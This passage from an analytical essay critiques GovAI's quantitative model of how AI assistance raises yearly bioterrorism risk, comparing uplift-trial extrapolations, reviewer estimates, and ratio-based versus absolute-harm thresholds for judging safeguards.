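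| Also others' laboratory success, 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% | 4.2 |
| Also twice as many attempts by STEM graduates and others | 1.14% | 7.0 |

Only the first change comes from the trial. It triples the risk and accounts for about a third of the total increase. The other changes are judgments about people and behaviour that the trial would not measure.

The doubled attempt rate makes the largest single difference, 0.45 points. GovAI argues that people who know that AI improves their chances will be more willing to try. It is reasonable to include this effect, which Murray and colleagues leave out of their calculation. But no data support the factor of 2, and three of the model's reviewers declined to raise the attempt rate at all, one of them because doing so seemed too speculative. Without the doubling, the risk rises 4.2-fold.

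### Carrying the trial result to PhDs and to everyone else

GovAI had to guess what a trial of STEM graduates implies for people with more or less skill. It uses 40% for PhDs and 1% for less skilled people, without a formula. Four formulas from the earlier section on measures of gain could be used instead. Applied to the trial, they give an absolute gain of 10 percentage points, a probability ratio of 11, an odds ratio of 12.2 and a failure ratio of 0.90.

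| Measure held constant | PhDs (baseline 20%) | Others (baseline 0.1%) | Yearly risk with AI | Ratio | Ratio without extra attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | 30% | 10.1% | 2.97% | 18 | 9.7 |
| Probability ratio | 220%, so capped at 100% | 1.1% | 1.52% | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| Odds ratio | 75% | 1.2% | 1.39% | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Failure ratio | 28% | 10.2% | 2.98% | 18 | 9.7 |
| GovAI's judgment | 40% | 1% | 1.14% | 7.0 | 4.2 |

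GovAI's choices lead to a lower risk than any of the four formulas. Most of the difference between the formulas comes from the "others" group, which is so large that a 10% success rate would add about five million capable people. The constant absolute gain and the constant failure ratio both imply that AI nearly erases the advantage of a STEM degree (10% success without one, 11% with one). That could happen if the AI did most of the work, but it is hard to believe for hands-on laboratory work. The other two formulas are more plausible for this group and give success rates close to the 1% that GovAI chose.

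The 40% success rate assumed for PhDs with AI falls between the values the formulas give. Whether AI helps PhDs less than graduates under this assumption depends on the measure. PhDs gain less on the ratio (2 against 11) and the odds ratio (2.7 against 12.2). They gain more in percentage points (20 against 10), and AI turns a quarter of their failures into successes, compared with a tenth of the graduates' failures. The rate chosen for PhDs matters because they account for most of the risk before AI is added. Raising it from 40% to 75% would add 0.21 percentage points to the yearly risk.

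Even for STEM graduates, using the trial result directly is questionable, because trial participants stay for three months and most attackers probably would not. The model's laboratory success rate is an average over everyone who works on an attack for at least a month, including people who soon give up. GovAI estimates that only 32% of these people last three months and 8% last a year. In its survey of experts, people who work for at least a year account for 63% of the successes predicted for STEM graduates.

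If AI adds ten percentage points for those who last at least three months and nothing for the rest, the average rises by 3.2 points, to 4.2% instead of 11%. With the other inputs unchanged, the yearly risk with AI would be 0.71%, or 4.4 times the risk without AI. The true figure could be higher, since AI might help people who work longer by more than ten points and might persuade people to keep going.

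### What the reviewers estimated

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) reviewed a draft and gave their own values for each parameter. They also gave an overall estimate, which could differ from the product of their parameter values. The instructions warned them about the multiple-stage fallacy, and their overall estimates were fairly close to the products.

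| | Baseline risk (90% interval) | Risk with AI (90% interval) | Baseline deaths per year | Deaths per year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| All reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Subject experts only, median | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 | 7,000 |

Risk rises sixfold in the reviewers' median estimates but only threefold in the subject experts'. These ratios are rough because the median baseline and scenario estimates may come from different people, so dividing one by the other may not give a ratio that any one person estimated. This problem probably explains why the experts' estimates of deaths rise by a factor of only 1.4 while their estimates of risk triple.

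The agreement with GovAI is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers read its estimates and reasons before giving their own. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a larger survey of people who had not seen GovAI's model. Drawing on the answers of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, GovAI reports that the yearly risk in the closest comparable question rises from 0.3% to about 2%, again about sevenfold. GovAI thinks the survey's baseline is higher partly because the question included laboratory accidents.

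Some reviewers objected to the model's structure. One found laboratory and operational success "too intertwined" to separate, and five doubted that the operational parameter was useful. Another pointed out that the person who handles the science may be bad at secrecy, which is a reason not to assume that someone who succeeds in the laboratory is more likely to succeed operationally.

GovAI's web summary gives different headline figures from the report: a rise in risk from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 deaths a year and $120 billion in damages. The two risk figures match the reviewers' medians, but the death figure matches neither set of estimates.

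### Judging by ratio

Decision-makers could respond to the sevenfold ratio or to the 12,000 extra deaths a year. Both come from the same model, but they depend on different inputs.

The main argument for the ratio is that uncertain quantities cancel out. GovAI puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic between 10% and 40%, and the deaths in an epidemic between 100,000 and 10 million. Both are the same with and without AI, so the risk ratio is 7 for any values in those ranges. Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uncertain biological data and the role of unwritten skill make credible baselines hard to set. This favours a measure that doesn't need all of them. Anthropic's thresholds of 2.8× and 5× and the proposed twofold floor are also ratios. The sevenfold figure would exceed all of them, while the trial result alone, at 2.9×, would only just exceed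 Anthropic's lower threshold.

However, only quantities that all groups share cancel out. The PhDs' attempt rate still matters because it affects their weight in the average. GovAI puts this rate at 0.3 per million people a year, with a range from 0.03 to 3.

| PhDs who try, per million per year | Baseline risk | Risk with AI | Ratio | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.05% | 0.92% | 17 | 0.86 points |
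| 0.3 | 0.16% | 1.14% | 7.0 | 0.97 points |
| 3 | 1.25% | 3.31% | 2.7 | 2.06 points |

Across that range the ratio changes more than sixfold, while the absolute gain changes by a factor of 2.4. If experts are more dangerous at baseline than GovAI estimates, the ratio makes AI look less important even though AI adds more risk. A rule based on the ratio would then be least strict where the added risk is greatest. Reporting a ratio for each group avoids this problem, because the group ratios of 2, 22 and 20 don't depend on how dangerous the other groups are.

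### Judging by absolute gain

Expected harm depends on the absolute gain in yearly risk, so a decision-maker can't estimate it from the ratio alone. A sevenfold rise adds 0.12 percentage points from the low end of the baseline interval, 0.02%, and 8.4 points from the high end, 1.4%. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the average that GovAI assumes, these gains amount to 3,000 and 210,000 expected extra deaths a year.

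An absolute threshold for the trial has a similar advantage. If AI raises the laboratory success rate of 20 million STEM graduates by ten percentage points, and 26% of the additional successful people would also succeed outside the laboratory, the number of capable people rises by 520,000, whether the baseline rate was 1% or 5%. The ratio of the laboratory success rate with AI to the rate without it would be 11 with the 1% baseline and 3 with the 5% baseline.

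Absolute figures are vulnerable to error in every uncertain input. GovAI converts 12,000 deaths into about $100 billion using the US government's value of $8.75 million for preventing one death. It also lists global estimates of $1.3 million to $3 million, which would put the harm at $16 billion to $36 billion.

GovAI compares its figure with OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". It gives that definition as $100 billion in one place, and in another quotes it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damage. The scenario meets the threshold for deaths. Damage of $100 billion is at the edge of the financial threshold or below it, depending on the wording. The comparison is also loose because the quoted definition gives the size of a harm but no period or probability. Any epidemic in the model would kill thousands of people and so count as severe harm,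 with or without AI. The 12,000 deaths a year are an average over many years with no attack and a rare year with millions of deaths.

That average is probably too low, because the published 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are the medians of the simulated results, not the means. The 90% intervals are very lopsided, running from 146 to 35,000 deaths at baseline and from 1,200 to 305,000 with AI. If the results are roughly lognormal, the means are about four times the medians, or 8,000 and 58,000 deaths. The gain would then be about 50,000 deaths a year, or more than $400 billion at the US value. The rebuilt table also supports a higher average, since a yearly risk of 1.14% times 2.5 million deaths is already 28,000.

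A ratio rule and a rule based on money can give different results for the same estimates. The reviewers' median estimate of risk rises sixfold, which exceeds every proposed ratio threshold. But their median estimate of deaths rises by 6,000 a year, a loss of about $50 billion at the US value per life, which is below the $100 billion threshold.

The ratio of probabilities also leaves out changes in the harm from each attack. In another scenario, GovAI assumes that AI also makes epidemics more likely after an attack and more deadly. The yearly risk rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000.

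Choosing safeguards requires an estimate of absolute harm to compare with their cost. GovAI estimates the yearly harm in the main scenario at about $100 billion, with an interval from $10 billion to $1 trillion. A safeguard that prevented most of this harm for $1 billion a year would be worthwhile anywhere in the interval, so the decision would not require a narrower estimate. If it cost $50 billion a year, for instance because it withheld useful models from scientists, it would be worthwhile at the central estimate but not at the low end.
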